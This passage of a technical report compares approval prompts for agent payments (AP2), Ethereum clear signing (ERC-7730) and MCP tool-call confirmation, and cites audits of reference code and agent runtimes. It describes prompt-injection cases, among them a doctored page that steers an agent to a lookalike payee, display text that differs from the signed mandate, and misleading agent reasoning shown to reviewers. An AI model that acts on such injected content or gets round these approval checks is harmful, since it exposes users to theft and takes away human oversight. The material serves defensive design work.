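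The specification also leaves open the order and wording of the facts, whether a delivery charge may be shown only after the user opens a "details" link, and how to handle a very long or misleading shop name. The surface need not show the user's original request beside the proposal. AP2 describes the user's consent as "informed" but gives no test for whether it is. It defines in detail what the record must contain but lets the developer decide how much of it to show the user.

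UCP adds a few requirements. The shopping platform must verify the merchant's signature before it presents the checkout to the user, and must display the links to the legal documents. A platform that signs on the user's behalf must first obtain the user's explicit consent through a trusted channel run by fixed code.

An example in AP2's documentation shows how the text a user sees could differ from what they sign. The agent sends a wallet a request containing two objects. One holds the text for the confirmation screen, which names "Generic Merchant", gives the price as USD 150.00 and lists one adult Holland Lop rabbit. The other holds the mandates to sign, with the amount as 15,000 cents. The amounts match in this example, but because the agent writes both objects, a misled agent could put $150 in the screen text and $1,500 in the Payment Mandate. If the wallet displayed the text without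 comparing it with the mandates, the user would sign a $1,500 mandate after seeing a price of $150.

The example is not binding, and such a wallet would breach the duty to display the mandate content. But developers copy examples, so a wallet would be safer if it ignored the agent's text and built the screen from the mandates.

The signature may come from a key other than the user's own. A wallet may sign with a key tied to a credential that the user's bank issued, or the company that provides the agent may sign with its own key. In the second case, merchants trust the company to have asked the user first, and the company must prevent the agent from accessing the key. AP2 would let the parties to a dispute use the mandates as evidence of what the user saw. That seems too strong, because a mandate records what the surface signed, which is guaranteed to match what was on the screen only if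 the surface was built properly.

### Approving a purchase or approving limits

AP2 has two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user approves the final purchase in these steps:

1. The agent assembles the order, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The surface displays them, the user authenticates, with a fingerprint for example, and the surface signs.
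4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks the order and starts the payment.

The user can see the actual goods, price and shop before agreeing. AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout, in which the merchant and the Trusted Surface communicate directly, can often replace this mode.

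In "Human Not Present" mode, the user gives a standing approval. The agent must first repeat what it understands the user wants, and the user confirms and authenticates. The surface then signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a particular order. When the agent later finds a suitable checkout, it creates "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the key.

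The merchant and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the limits in the open ones. If they do not recognize a limit, they must treat it as failed. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request may bring the user back to confirm the purchase.

Version 0.2 defines limits on the following:

- the merchants, and the acceptable items with their quantities
- the payees, payment instruments and payment initiation firms
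- the amount of each payment and the total budget
- the frequency and number of payments
- the dates on which payment may take place

A further limit ties the open Payment Mandate to its open Checkout Mandate. None of the standard limits covers delivery dates or return terms. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a merchant that does not support one must refuse the purchase. The documentation's example of a suitable task is buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits can express the price, but they can express closeness to the stage only if the agent can list every acceptable ticket by its identifier.

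### Shoes for up to €120

Suppose a user wants a particular running shoe in size 42, in black or blue, for up to €120, from Fleetfoot or Harbour Shoes, by Friday. The agent turns this into open mandates that permit buying one pair from a list of product numbers and paying either shop up to 12,000 euro cents by the end of Friday. The user approves these limits on the Trusted Surface and leaves.

On Thursday the agent finds the shoes at both shops. Harbour Shoes charges €99 plus €13 for delivery, and Fleetfoot charges €125 with delivery included.

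| Limit | Who checks it | Harbour Shoes, €112 | Fleetfoot, €125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant on the list | Merchant | Pass | Pass |
| One pair from the list | Merchant | Pass | Pass |
| Payee on the list | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| No more than €120 | Credential provider | Pass | Fail |
| Payment by Friday | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |

The agent can complete the €112 purchase without asking the user again. The credential provider must refuse the €125 payment, though the agent could still ask the user to approve that checkout directly. Under AP2, the agent reveals only the parts of the list that a shop needs, so Harbour Shoes does not learn that the user would have accepted Fleetfoot.

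The user does not see the Harbour Shoes checkout before the payment goes through, so they do not know which shop and colour the agent chose, or that delivery accounts for €13 of the price. If the checkout also stated that the shoes were a clearance item without free returns and would arrive the following Wednesday, the agent could accept both terms, because no limit covered returns or delivery dates.

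The deadline is the most likely source of trouble because it limits when the payment happens, while a user who says "by Friday" may well mean that the shoes should arrive by then. The shoes could arrive too late for a Saturday race even though the purchase passed every check. The documentation encourages developers to notify users when an agent acts alone, but a notice after payment helps only if the user can still cancel or return the shoes.

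### Two gaps in the reference code

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested the reference code for version 0.2 of the protocol. They ran its mandate checks and read the source code of its sample approval card. The code rejected every attempt they made to get round the signed limits. They could not hide a large amount by adding a negative one, because a payment has a single amount field. A false display name did not redirect a payment either, because the code compares merchant identifiers. They propose an approval system of their own, so they had some interest in finding faults, which makes these results more persuasive.

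They did find that two different payees can look the same to the user on the sample card. The card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature protects a payment to the payee's identifier. The card also doesn't limit the name's length or deal with invisible characters.

Suppose a stranger registers as "Harbour Shoes" under a new identifier, and a doctored web page leads the agent to put that identifier in the mandate. The user reads "Harbour Shoes" and approves. Every later check succeeds because the signed mandate contains the stranger's identifier. The approval card would be safer if it also showed the shop's verified web address, but AP2 makes the website field optional and does not specify who must verify it. A similar problem could affect the goods, because AP2 matches items by product number while the user would normally read their titles.

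The other gap concerns budgets. Let B be the total budget, a₁ to aₙ₋₁ the amounts already paid, and aₙ the next payment. The credential provider should allow the payment only if

a₁ + … + aₙ₋₁ + aₙ ≤ B.

The reference code does not store the amounts of earlier payments, so the integrator, meaning the company that builds AP2 into its product, must store them and supply them at each check. If it doesn't, the code treats the earlier total as zero and checks only that the current payment, aₙ, is no more than the budget, B. With a €200 budget, three payments of €150 would all pass, even though the user approved a prompt that showed €200 as the limit on the total.

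Kodathala and colleagues class these as problems with the sample code and its integration, because neither breaks the signed mandate. That is fair to the protocol, since the specification calls for a trusted surface and requires tracking of the total. But it is less reassuring to users, who depend on the finished product.

A single purchase also requires a record of earlier payments. Suppose Fleetfoot cut its price to €115 and the agent sent an order to each shop. Each order would pass when checked alone, and neither shop would know about the other order. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection. But AP2 treats the agent as untrusted, and credential providers may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. A user who approved "one pair" therefore relies on someone to enforce the rule against reuse.

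### Whether users should approve limits

Approving limits in advance makes the most sense when timing matters. Concert tickets may sell out before the user can answer a prompt, and a price may drop overnight. Limits also save the user from approving many similar purchases one by one.

Limits also make prompt injection far less damaging than it could be if the agent had unrestricted access to the user's card. Even if an injection leads the agent to choose badly, the merchant and the credential provider will refuse anything outside the signed limits. With the mandates above and protection against repeat orders, the user can lose no more than €120, on a pair of the listed shoes from one of two known shops.

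A user who approves limits agrees to purchases they have not seen. The agent buys the shoes that arrive after the race because they satisfy the limits, even though the user would have rejected them after seeing the final checkout. It misses the €125 pair, which the limits exclude but the user might have wanted if it would arrive on Friday. Tighter limits reduce unwanted purchases but usually rule out more of the wanted ones. A maximum price also does not stop a misled agent from paying €120 for shoes that cost €112 elsewhere.

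The agent also drafts the limits. If it has misunderstood the request, or someone has tampered with its instructions, the user's only chance to notice is when approving those limits. A checkout can show the shop, the price and the delivery date, but a prompt for limits appears before the agent has chosen a purchase, so the user has to imagine what the limits might allow.

Approving limits seems reasonable when the user would be content with any purchase the limits allow, such as a standard ink cartridge from a familiar shop. Approving limits is a poor substitute for seeing the checkout when delivery, fit or return terms could change the user's decision. Although AP2 does not require it, the surface should show what the limits leave out when the agent is buying the shoes: "The agent may spend up to €120, including delivery, without asking again. There is no limit on when the shoes arrive or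 whether you can return them."

European users may get another prompt anyway, because dynamic linking generally requires the payer to know the exact amount, not just a maximum of €120. AP2 allows any party to challenge a payment and send the user to a trusted surface, such as a banking app, to confirm it. A bank's prompt could show that Harbour Shoes is charging €112, but probably not that the shoes will arrive on Wednesday.

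## Readable transaction approvals on Ethereum

The Agent Payments Protocol specifies what a user signs but lets developers decide how much of it to show. Ethereum wallet makers have worked on how to show users what they are signing, because their users have spent years signing records they could not read.

Ethereum is a public ledger, kept by thousands of computers, that records who owns digital assets and runs programs called smart contracts. A user changes the ledger by signing a transaction with a secret key. A wallet stores the key and may be an app or a small separate device with its own screen (a hardware wallet). Usually a website prepares the transaction, and the wallet shows an approval prompt before signing. The website's role here is like that of an AI agent proposing an action. A mistaken approval can be expensive because no bank can reverse a transfer.

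### Blind signing

Suppose a user wants to send a friend 100 USDT, a token issued by the company Tether and worth about a dollar. The transaction goes to Tether's smart contract and carries 136 characters of data, called calldata, that tell the contract what to do. The calldata starts with a9059cbb, continues with the friend's address padded with zeros, and ends in 5f5e100, which is 100,000,000 written in base 16.

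Blind signing means approving transaction data without being able to read it. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing* that wallets often show information that is accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise. A wallet that prints all 136 characters discloses everything, but the user still can't tell the amount or the recipient. According to the developer tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, some hardware wallets make users turn on blind signing before they can proceed. Software wallets decode the data only for contracts they recognize.

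In 2025 the crypto exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft to which blind signing contributed, and the matter became urgent.

A tamper-proof screen can still show a transaction that the user doesn't understand. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* distinguishes trusted screens, which the company's hardware wallets already provide, from transactions that people can understand. Making transactions understandable is harder to do at scale, because each type needs its own explanation.

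### What EIP-712 added

Ethereum users also sign messages that a contract can act on later, such as permission for an exchange to take some of their tokens. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard, gives these messages named fields with declared types. Its sample message is a letter with contents and a name and wallet address for both the sender and the recipient. A message also has a domain, which commonly identifies the application, the contract that will check the signature, and the chain (the specific Ethereum-compatible ledger the message is for). The signature covers all of this, so changing any field afterwards invalidates it.

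With EIP-712, a wallet can show a permission as a list of named values instead of a bare code:

- spender: 0x5aAe…eAed
- amount: 100000000
- expiration: 1709191632

A user asked to sign a message that lets someone spend their tokens cannot tell from the raw numbers whether the permission covers a hundred dollars or a hundred million. In one such message, two numbers are both typed as integers, but one is an amount of tokens and the other is a date, 29 February 2024. Contract calls have the same problem, because their functions and arguments are described in the application binary interface (ABI), which developers write for other developers. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) conclude in *ERC-7730* that neither the message's types nor the ABI contains enough information for a wallet to display the data properly. The wallet also needs to know what each number represents and, for an amount,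 which token it refers to and how many decimal places that token uses.

Some wallets instead simulate a transaction and show how the user's balances would change. Inabinet's *Ethereum Foundation Introduces Clear Signing to End Blind Transaction Approvals* points out that moving tokens to another chain can look like a total loss, because the simulation doesn't show them arriving there. Decoding the contract's ABI is no safer, since the developer of a malicious contract can choose reassuring function names.

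### The parts of a descriptor

ERC-7730 puts the missing information in a descriptor, a text file separate from the contract, so a developer can describe an existing contract without changing it. The file has three sections: context, metadata and display.

The **context** section lists the chains and contract addresses the descriptor applies to. For an EIP-712 message, it can also require specific values in the domain. A wallet must check these constraints before it uses anything else in the file. Otherwise a thief could attach Tether's descriptor to a different contract.

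The **metadata** section holds facts that stay the same between transactions, such as the owner's name and website. It can also translate codes into readable words. For example, a lending contract might record the type of interest rate as 1 or 2, and the wallet would use the metadata to show "stable" or "variable" instead.

The **display** section has an entry under "formats" for each function it describes. To find the entry for a token transfer, the wallet hashes the function's name and parameter types, transfer(address,uint256), and compares the first four bytes, a9059cbb, with the start of the calldata. If no entry matches, the wallet should show the raw values with a label such as "Unknown function", and it must not use another function's entry.

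Every entry needs an **intent**, a short plain description of the action, such as "Send". It also lists the **fields** to show, each with a path to a value in the transaction, a label, and usually a format that makes the value readable. For a transfer, the "Amount" field uses the token format and the "To" field uses the address format.

**Visibility rules** determine whether a field appears:

| Rule | Effect |
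|---|---|
| always | The wallet shows the field. This is the default. |
| optional | The wallet may show it. |
| never | The wallet hides it. |
| ifNotIn | The wallet shows it unless its value is on a list. |
| mustMatch | The wallet hides it but checks that its value is on a list, and should raise an error if it is not. |

These rules let a developer specify which details they consider material. For example, if a fee field uses "ifNotIn" with a list containing only zero, the wallet shows any nonzero fee. "mustMatch" is safer than "never" because the wallet hides a value only after confirming that it is one the developer expected. With "never", the user cannot tell apart two transactions that differ only in the hidden value.

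An entry may also contain a template for a **one-sentence summary**, such as "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills the gaps with values formatted exactly as they would be in separate fields. The template may use only fields that are always visible. If the wallet cannot fill any one of the gaps, it must discard the sentence and show the intent and the fields separately. This prevents a summary that names the recipient but omits the amount. Small devices may skip the sentence, which is one reason every entry must have an intent.

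### Sending 100 USDT

For the payment to the friend, the wallet works as follows:

1. It checks that the transaction goes to Tether's contract on a chain listed in the context.
2. It matches a9059cbb to the entry for transfers.
3. It reads the raw amount, 100,000,000, and the recipient's address from the calldata.
4. It divides the raw amount by 10⁶, because USDT has six decimals, and adds the token's symbol to get "100 USDT".
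5. It looks up a trusted name for the address and finds cyberdrk.eth.
6. It fills in the template: "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth".

In general, a raw amount v of a token with d decimals appears as v / 10ᵈ. The facts in this short sentence come from several places:

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| The raw amount, 100,000,000 | Transaction |
| The recipient's address | Transaction |
| The token's contract and the chain | Transaction |
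| The action is "Send" | Descriptor |
| Which values to show, with their labels and formats | Descriptor |
| Six decimals and the symbol USDT | The token's contract or the wallet's token data, or the descriptor if the contract lacks them |
| The name cyberdrk.eth | Wallet, from the user's contacts or the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of names for addresses |
| Layout on the screen | Wallet |

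The user's signature covers the facts from the transaction but not the descriptor or the names. If a descriptor wrongly gave USDT eight decimals, the screen would show "Send 1 USDT" but the contract would move 100. An example in the specification itself makes this kind of mistake, giving DAI, another dollar token, six decimals instead of 18. A wallet that followed the example would show a trillionth of a DAI as 1 DAI.

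ERC-7730 is the clearest working example of separating a prompt's content from its rendering. The descriptor specifies which facts the user needs, and the wallet fits them to its screen. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* reproduces the Tether descriptor from the public registry. This descriptor has no sentence template, so a wallet using it would show the action, the amount and the recipient on three short lines. With a template, a phone app could show the same facts in one sentence. If the wallet cannot decrypt an encrypted amount, the prompt can read "Send [Encrypted Amount] to cyberdrk.eth", so the user at least knows that a material fact is missing.

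Developers can also test the content apart from any particular screen. The registry requires at least one sample transaction for every function in a descriptor, and the text a wallet should display for it. Its software runs each sample through existing implementations and reports any differences. A team writing approval prompts for an agent's tool calls could test them in much the same way.

The separation is incomplete because all labels and intents are in English. "Send", for example, both identifies the action and sets the wording used to describe it. A French wallet maker would have to translate the labels of every descriptor and might change their meaning.

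The way a wallet displays a transaction can also hide information. The developer tutorial describes a swap, in which a contract exchanges one token for another. The fields include the recipient, but the summary reads only "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". USDC is a dollar token, and WETH is a tokenized form of Ethereum's own currency. A hacked website could replace the recipient with a thief's address, and the summary would not change. The specification tells wallets to show either the summary or the separate fields. It recommends giving access to the fields as well but does not strictly require it, even though the recipient is supposed to be always visible. A safer rule would require the summary to include every field that is supposed to be always visible, or the wallet to show the missing ones beside it.

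### The launch and the registry

Ledger has campaigned for readable approvals since 2023 and started ERC-7730 and its first registry. On 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, launched the current version with a working group of wallet makers and security firms. Sourcify, a service that publishes the verified source code of contracts, lists four components in *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum*: the standard, a registry of descriptors, a way for reviewers to vouch for them, and software libraries for developers. The Foundation hosts the registry as a neutral steward, and anyone may copy it. Sourcify called the standard ready to use, although the specification was still a draft in November 2026.

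Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write its descriptors, since they know best what its functions do, but anyone can submit one. Automated checks compare the file with the contract's verified ABI and addresses, and maintainers then screen it for errors and signs of malice. According to Ledger's submission guide, the most common reasons for rejection include misleading or incomplete labels and addresses that do not belong to the claimed application. However, the tutorial warns that inclusion does not imply an audit or endorsement.

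Independent reviewers can check a descriptor more closely and publish a signed statement, or attestation, that it faithfully represents its contract. Wallet makers choose whose attestations to accept. For example, one might use only descriptors that Ledger or the security firm Cyfrin has approved. Cyfrin has published a first round of attestations.

By May 2026 more than 40 applications had published descriptors, including the exchange Uniswap and the lending service Aave, according to Bankless' *Ethereum's Clear Signal*. Ledger's hardware wallets already supported the standard. Trezor, which also makes hardware wallets, has since added it to four of its models, according to its *Clear Signing*. The software wallet Ambire has adopted it too. Ledger also puts some pressure on developers. Under the rules in its *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*, it will not approve an app that offers staking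 or similar services inside its wallet if even one of the app's contract calls lacks a readable display.

Coverage remains small compared with the more than 28 million verified contracts in Sourcify's collection. That comparison probably understates how much users can read, because a few popular contracts handle a large share of transactions. A count of applications does not measure how many prompts are still unreadable, or whether readable prompts lead users to refuse more bad transactions.

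### When the descriptor is wrong

A descriptor can mislead users even when its context section ties it to a contract. For example, a descriptor for a function that lets another party spend the user's tokens could mark the amount as "never" visible. The user would then see who may spend the tokens but not how many. *ERC-8176*, a forum discussion of the attestation standard, gives a hidden approval amount as an example of how a technically valid file could deceive users. The registry's sample transactions might not expose the omission, because the person who writes the descriptor also writes the expected display. A maintainer or reviewer would have to notice it.

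An accurate descriptor can also become wrong. Users often send transactions to a proxy, a contract with a fixed address that passes each call to code its owner can replace. The specification ties the descriptor to the proxy's address, so after an upgrade the descriptor may still label a function "Deposit" even though the function now behaves differently. Reviewers can revoke an attestation, but they would have to keep watching every contract they had approved. One participant in the *ERC-8176* discussion thinks this is unfair to reviewers and proposes recording in the descriptor which part of a contract can change, so that the wallet can check that part before relying on the description.

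Even a correct descriptor depends on outside data. Castillo and colleagues describe a worthless token whose contract returns the symbol "USDT" and six decimals. A user who swaps real tokens for "at least 100 USDT" could receive the fake. Wallets can reduce this risk by keeping a list of known tokens and warning about any others. One-sentence summaries create another risk, because an attacker could put "to vitalik.eth" in a token's name. The wallet would then display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…", and a hurried reader might stop at the first recipient. Separate labelled fields make this trick easier to spot.

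Some contracts are hard to describe truthfully at all. A developer in *EIP-7730*, the forum discussion of the descriptor format, asked about a contract that makes a list of payments, some from the user's wallet and some from money the contract already holds. Suppose the list contains:

| Payment | Amount | Paid by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 USDC | User |
| 2 | 900 USDC | Contract |
| 3 | 70 DAI | User |

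A user might spend 50 USDC and 70 DAI in a transaction that also includes payments from others. Showing every payment makes the cost look much higher than it is, and showing only the first hides the DAI. The wallet should show only the user's payments, but the "ifNotIn" rule can check only a field's value, not who makes the payment. Sourcify defends such limits, arguing that wallets need to stay simple and that a full programming language inside descriptors would create new risks. It suggests that the standard can handle "maybe 99%" of cases, but this is a guess.

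### When there is no descriptor

If a wallet finds no descriptor, the user is usually back to blind signing. The prompt for an honest new application can then be as unreadable as the prompt for a thief's contract. A missing descriptor is only a weak warning as long as honest applications often lack one too.

Removing a bad descriptor can make this worse. If the registry deletes the descriptor of a contract that hackers have taken over, the wallet will treat the contract like any other without one. One participant in the *EIP-7730* discussion argued that revoking the attestation is enough, because a strict wallet would then refuse to show the readable version. Another replied that this won't always be enough because users will commonly fall back on blind signing for many years, and proposed an explicit "removed - malicious" status that triggers a warning. Without such a warning, revocation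 protects users only if the wallet also stops them from signing the unreadable version.

Wallet makers could block blind signing, but then many people would be unable to use contracts that lack an accepted descriptor. *ERC-8283*, a proposal for a registry on Ethereum itself, warns that the present registry could become a bottleneck that limits which contracts people can use. Anyone could add a descriptor to the proposed registry, and attestations would help wallets choose among them. This would prevent a single host from keeping developers out, but it would also let in more bad descriptors. *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide for wallet makers, says that even the existing registry may contain low-quality or malicious entries and leaves wallets to filter them.

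A more open registry makes it more important for the prompt to show where its description came from. A participant in the *ERC-8176* discussion suggests distinguishing descriptors that only the project has published from those an independent party has attested, and marking any that reviewers have revoked or disputed. "Published by the project" would be an accurate label for the first kind, but "verified" would imply a check that nobody had made.

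### When a readable transaction does harm

A wallet can accurately describe a transaction that steals the user's money. If a hacked website replaces the intended recipient's address with an attacker's, the prompt will correctly show the attacker's address. The user can catch the change only by comparing that address with the one they meant to use. A familiar name helps, but many addresses have none, and wallets often shorten addresses on small screens. If a wallet shows only four characters at each end, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts (16⁸) to generate an address that looks the same, which is feasible on an ordinary graphics card. Castillo and colleagues recommend showing the full address beside any name.

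Permissions to spend are dangerous in another way. A contract's "approve" function is a kind of standing approval that lets a spender take tokens later, up to a limit, instead of moving them at once. Tether's descriptor labels the action "Approve" and has the wallet show extremely large limits as "Unlimited". These labels are accurate but don't explain the effect, so someone unfamiliar with the function may not realize that the spender could take all their USDT, including any they receive next year. A prompt could state this directly: "Let this contract take any amount of your USDT, now or later, until you cancel."

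Descriptors also show what the user is asking a contract to do, which may differ from what its code does. A fraudulent savings scheme could have a readable "Deposit 100 USDC" prompt and never return the money. Some contributors to the standard are working on ways to simulate a transaction's outcome and have the ledger enforce it. If the user approved a loss of no more than 100 USDC, for example, the ledger could cancel the transaction if it took more. This would stop a contract from taking extra tokens during the deposit, but it wouldn't stop the contract's owner from keeping the deposit.

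## Confirmation of tool calls in assistants and agent frameworks

An Ethereum wallet can show a readable prompt only if someone has already described the contract. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have the same problem on a larger scale, since they can act through almost any software that a developer connects to them. Developers often connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models use outside tools. MCP recommends that applications ask the user to confirm tool calls, but it doesn't specify what the prompt must show.

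Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks an assistant to share the club's accounts with its new accountant, Dana. The assistant can use an online file store, and the model writes this tool call:

- tool: share_folder
- folder: f_8812
- person: dana@example.org

The folder contains the accounts, but also the players' medical forms. The call doesn't specify what Dana may do with the files, so the file store lets her edit and delete them by default.

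### What the protocol requires

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as those of the file store. An MCP client is the part of the assistant's application that connects to servers. The server gives the client a list of its tools, each with a name and a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. The client passes the model's tool calls to the server, which carries them out. The client can pause before it sends a call, so it is the natural place for an approval prompt.

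Technical standards often put certain words in capitals to give them a fixed force. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and MAY a free choice. The rules on confirming tool calls are in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026:

| Rule | Force |
|---|---|
| There is always a person who can refuse tool calls | SHOULD |
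| The application presents confirmation prompts for operations | SHOULD |
| The client asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| The client shows the tool's inputs to the user before calling the server | SHOULD |
| The application makes clear which tools the model can use | SHOULD |
| The client treats tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | MUST |
| The application chooses how users interact with tools | Free choice |

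Every rule about asking the user is a SHOULD, so a developer who runs an agent in a sealed test environment, for example, could leave out the prompts and still comply. One rule covers operations in general, while another covers only "sensitive" ones, and each client has to decide which operations are sensitive. The draft text on the official Model Context Protocol site had the same wording in November 2026.

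The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) seemed stricter. It stated that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", although by the usual convention only an upper-case "MUST" has a defined force. It added that users should understand what each tool does before authorizing it. But the treasurer may understand that share_folder shares folders and still not know which folder this call will share.

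The recommendation to show the tool's inputs comes closest to a rule about what the prompt must show. Its stated purpose is to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. In this case, the prompt would show f_8812 and Dana's address, so the treasurer could catch a wrong address. It would not show what is in the folder, because the call identifies the folder only by a code. It also would not show the right to edit and delete, because that comes from the file store's default setting, not from an argument in the call.

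Codes of this kind may become more common. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that its July revision no longer has sessions, in which a server remembers earlier calls. A server that needs to keep track of something should instead give the model a handle, a short code that the model passes back in later calls. The specification gives the example of a shopping basket with the handle bsk_a1b2c3, and it favours handles that reveal nothing about their contents because readable ones encourage guessing. If the same shop offered a tool for placing the order, the handle might be its only argument. A client could then show the user the complete input without showing the goods or the price. The client could avoid this by asking the server what the basket contains, but MCP doesn't require it to.

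### Tool annotations

A server can attach annotations to a tool, which are short claims about how the tool behaves. Besides a display title, there are four:

| Annotation | What it claims if true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
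| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can do damage. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote that clients mostly use annotations to decide whether to ask the user for approval. For example, a client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without a prompt but ask before running a destructive one.

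An annotation describes the tool and stays the same for every call. The file store's share_folder tool would have the same annotation whether the assistant was sharing a lunch menu with a colleague or medical forms with a stranger. The maintainers give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up old files and then sees a dialog listing what it is about to delete. That list has to come from the call, because the annotation gives only a general warning that the tool deletes things. At the time of their post, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

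Annotations also come from the server, so they may be wrong or deliberately misleading. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call them hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The maintainers report that, in practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. If a treasurer installs the file store in such a client, the assistant will rely on the store's annotations of its own tools without asking the treasurer whether to trust them.

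The risk of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. The maintainers point out that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and that the danger arises when an agent can read private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. A fixed label on share_folder cannot show the treasurer that the assistant has just read an email from someone unknown. The Model Context Protocol's working group on annotations lists as an open question whether annotations should be able to change between calls. The group is also discussing a draft proposal for checks before a tool runs. Such a check would help the treasurer if it let the file store report that f_8812 contains medical forms.

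### Elicitation

Elicitation lets an MCP server request input from the user while it handles a call. The file store might use it to ask which of two folders the treasurer meant. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server writes a message explaining why it needs the user's input, and the client displays it. In form mode, the user fills in fields. In URL mode, which servers MUST use for secrets such as passwords and payment credentials, the client sends the user to a web page. The user can accept or decline the request, or cancel by closing it without choosing.

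In form mode, an "accept" means only that the user submitted the form, not that they approved an action. In URL mode, it means the user agreed to the interaction, but doesn't show that they completed anything on the page. The request has no required field for an action's tool, target or effect, so the user learns about these only if the server includes them in its message.

A developer could use a form as an approval prompt, with the message "Share the folder?" and a checkbox. Kodathala and colleagues tried something similar with MCP's Python library. Their test server proposed a payment of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another. The client received identical requests for both, so a user could not have told them apart, and each payment ran after an "accept".

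MCP has stricter rules for elicitation than for tool calls. The client MUST make clear which server is requesting information and MUST offer clear ways to decline and cancel. Before it opens a web page, it MUST display the page's domain and obtain the user's consent. If the client follows these rules, the treasurer will see which website a link leads to, but for a tool call, MCP only recommends showing who will receive the club's files.

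### From the tool call to the words on the screen

MCP lets a client show the user either a trusted display of the call or the agent's description of it. A trusted display might ask "Share folder f_8812 with dana@example.org?", while the agent might write "I'll share the accounts with your accountant. OK?" The agent's version is much easier to read, but it will probably omit anything the model overlooked, such as medical forms in the folder. A prompt could combine the two by showing the facts from the call first, followed by an explanation labeled as the model's.

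Amazon has published two sets of guidance on such prompts. One is *User authorized actions* (2025, updated September 2026), part of Cloudscape, its public design system for web applications. It describes a dialog for tool calls whose title names the tool, as in "Allow list_pull_requests?" Amazon lists a description as optional, but later in the document tells designers to include one for users who may not recognize the tool's name. To keep the dialog compact, designers can put parameters in an optional section that the user has to expand. In its shortest form, the treasurer's prompt would be "Allow share_folder?", with Dana's address in the collapsed section or missing.

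Cloudscape's examples contain more than this minimum, especially when the stakes are higher. A prompt to deploy new software names the service, the version and the destination, and states that the user can return to the old version for 24 hours. A prompt to delete three groups of databases names each group, warns that the backups will also be deleted, and adds that other services still depend on two of the groups. The user could not get most of these facts about the action's effect from the tool's name and arguments. However, the guidance doesn't specify where the facts should come from. Fixed code could look up which services use a database, or the model could write the warning without checking, and the dialog would look the same either way.

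Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives different advice to organizations whose staff review agents' actions. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists showing reviewers only the proposed action as a common mistake, because it turns review into a formality. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the potential consequences, with the main factors highlighted. The advice differs from Cloudscape's partly because someone using Cloudscape's dialog is already in a conversation with the agent, while a reviewer in AWS's guidance may be a colleague who opens an email an hour later.

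Showing the agent's reasoning can mislead reviewers, because an agent that a false document has misled will give misleading reasons. Elsewhere in the same guidance, AWS warns against relying on a language model to judge how risky a request is if the model has read the same untrusted material, and it wants fixed rules to make the final decision. It gives no such warning about the reasoning that reviewers see, but the same caution should apply, because a reviewer who finds the reasons convincing may not check them against the call.

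The two documents conflict over standing approvals. Cloudscape's dialog offers "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow", and the last covers every future call to the same tool in every conversation. AWS advises against approving a whole type of operation without limits on its parameters, because this effectively removes human oversight from all such operations. It says each standing approval should cover a specific command, resource or pattern of parameters, and riskier operations should either not qualify or need confirming again at intervals.

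"Always allow" for share_folder would let the assistant share any folder with anyone. In Cloudscape, the option is meant for routine calls, and it is narrow enough for a tool that only looks up the weather. But a single tool can make both routine and dangerous calls. AWS's rule is safer for any tool whose calls have a recipient or can change something, and "Always allow sharing this folder with Dana" would satisfy it.

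### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers who build their own agents usually start from a ready-made runtime that can pause for approval. According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock Agents pauses before running a function if user confirmation is switched on, and sends the function's name and parameter values to the developer's application. The application must then show them to the user.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes in October 2026 to find out what such a pause guarantees. They wrote a test program for each one and ran nine of them with a scripted stand-in for the language model, so the results did not depend on a real model's output. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model, so they examined its released code instead. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two ways of asking a person, which the audit lists separately, for a total of twelve rows.

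The researchers tested binding by checking whether the action that ran could differ from the one approved. They did not count changes made by the approver, who may legitimately correct an argument. A runtime passed if its approved action was safe both from anyone able to resume the paused run and from anyone able to write to its stored data. It got a partial result if it resisted only the first, and it failed if it did not resist even that. They could measure binding in eight rows:

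| Result | Runtime or approval method |
|---|---|
| Pass (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval of code, MCP's Python library |
| Partial (1) | Google's Agent Development Kit |
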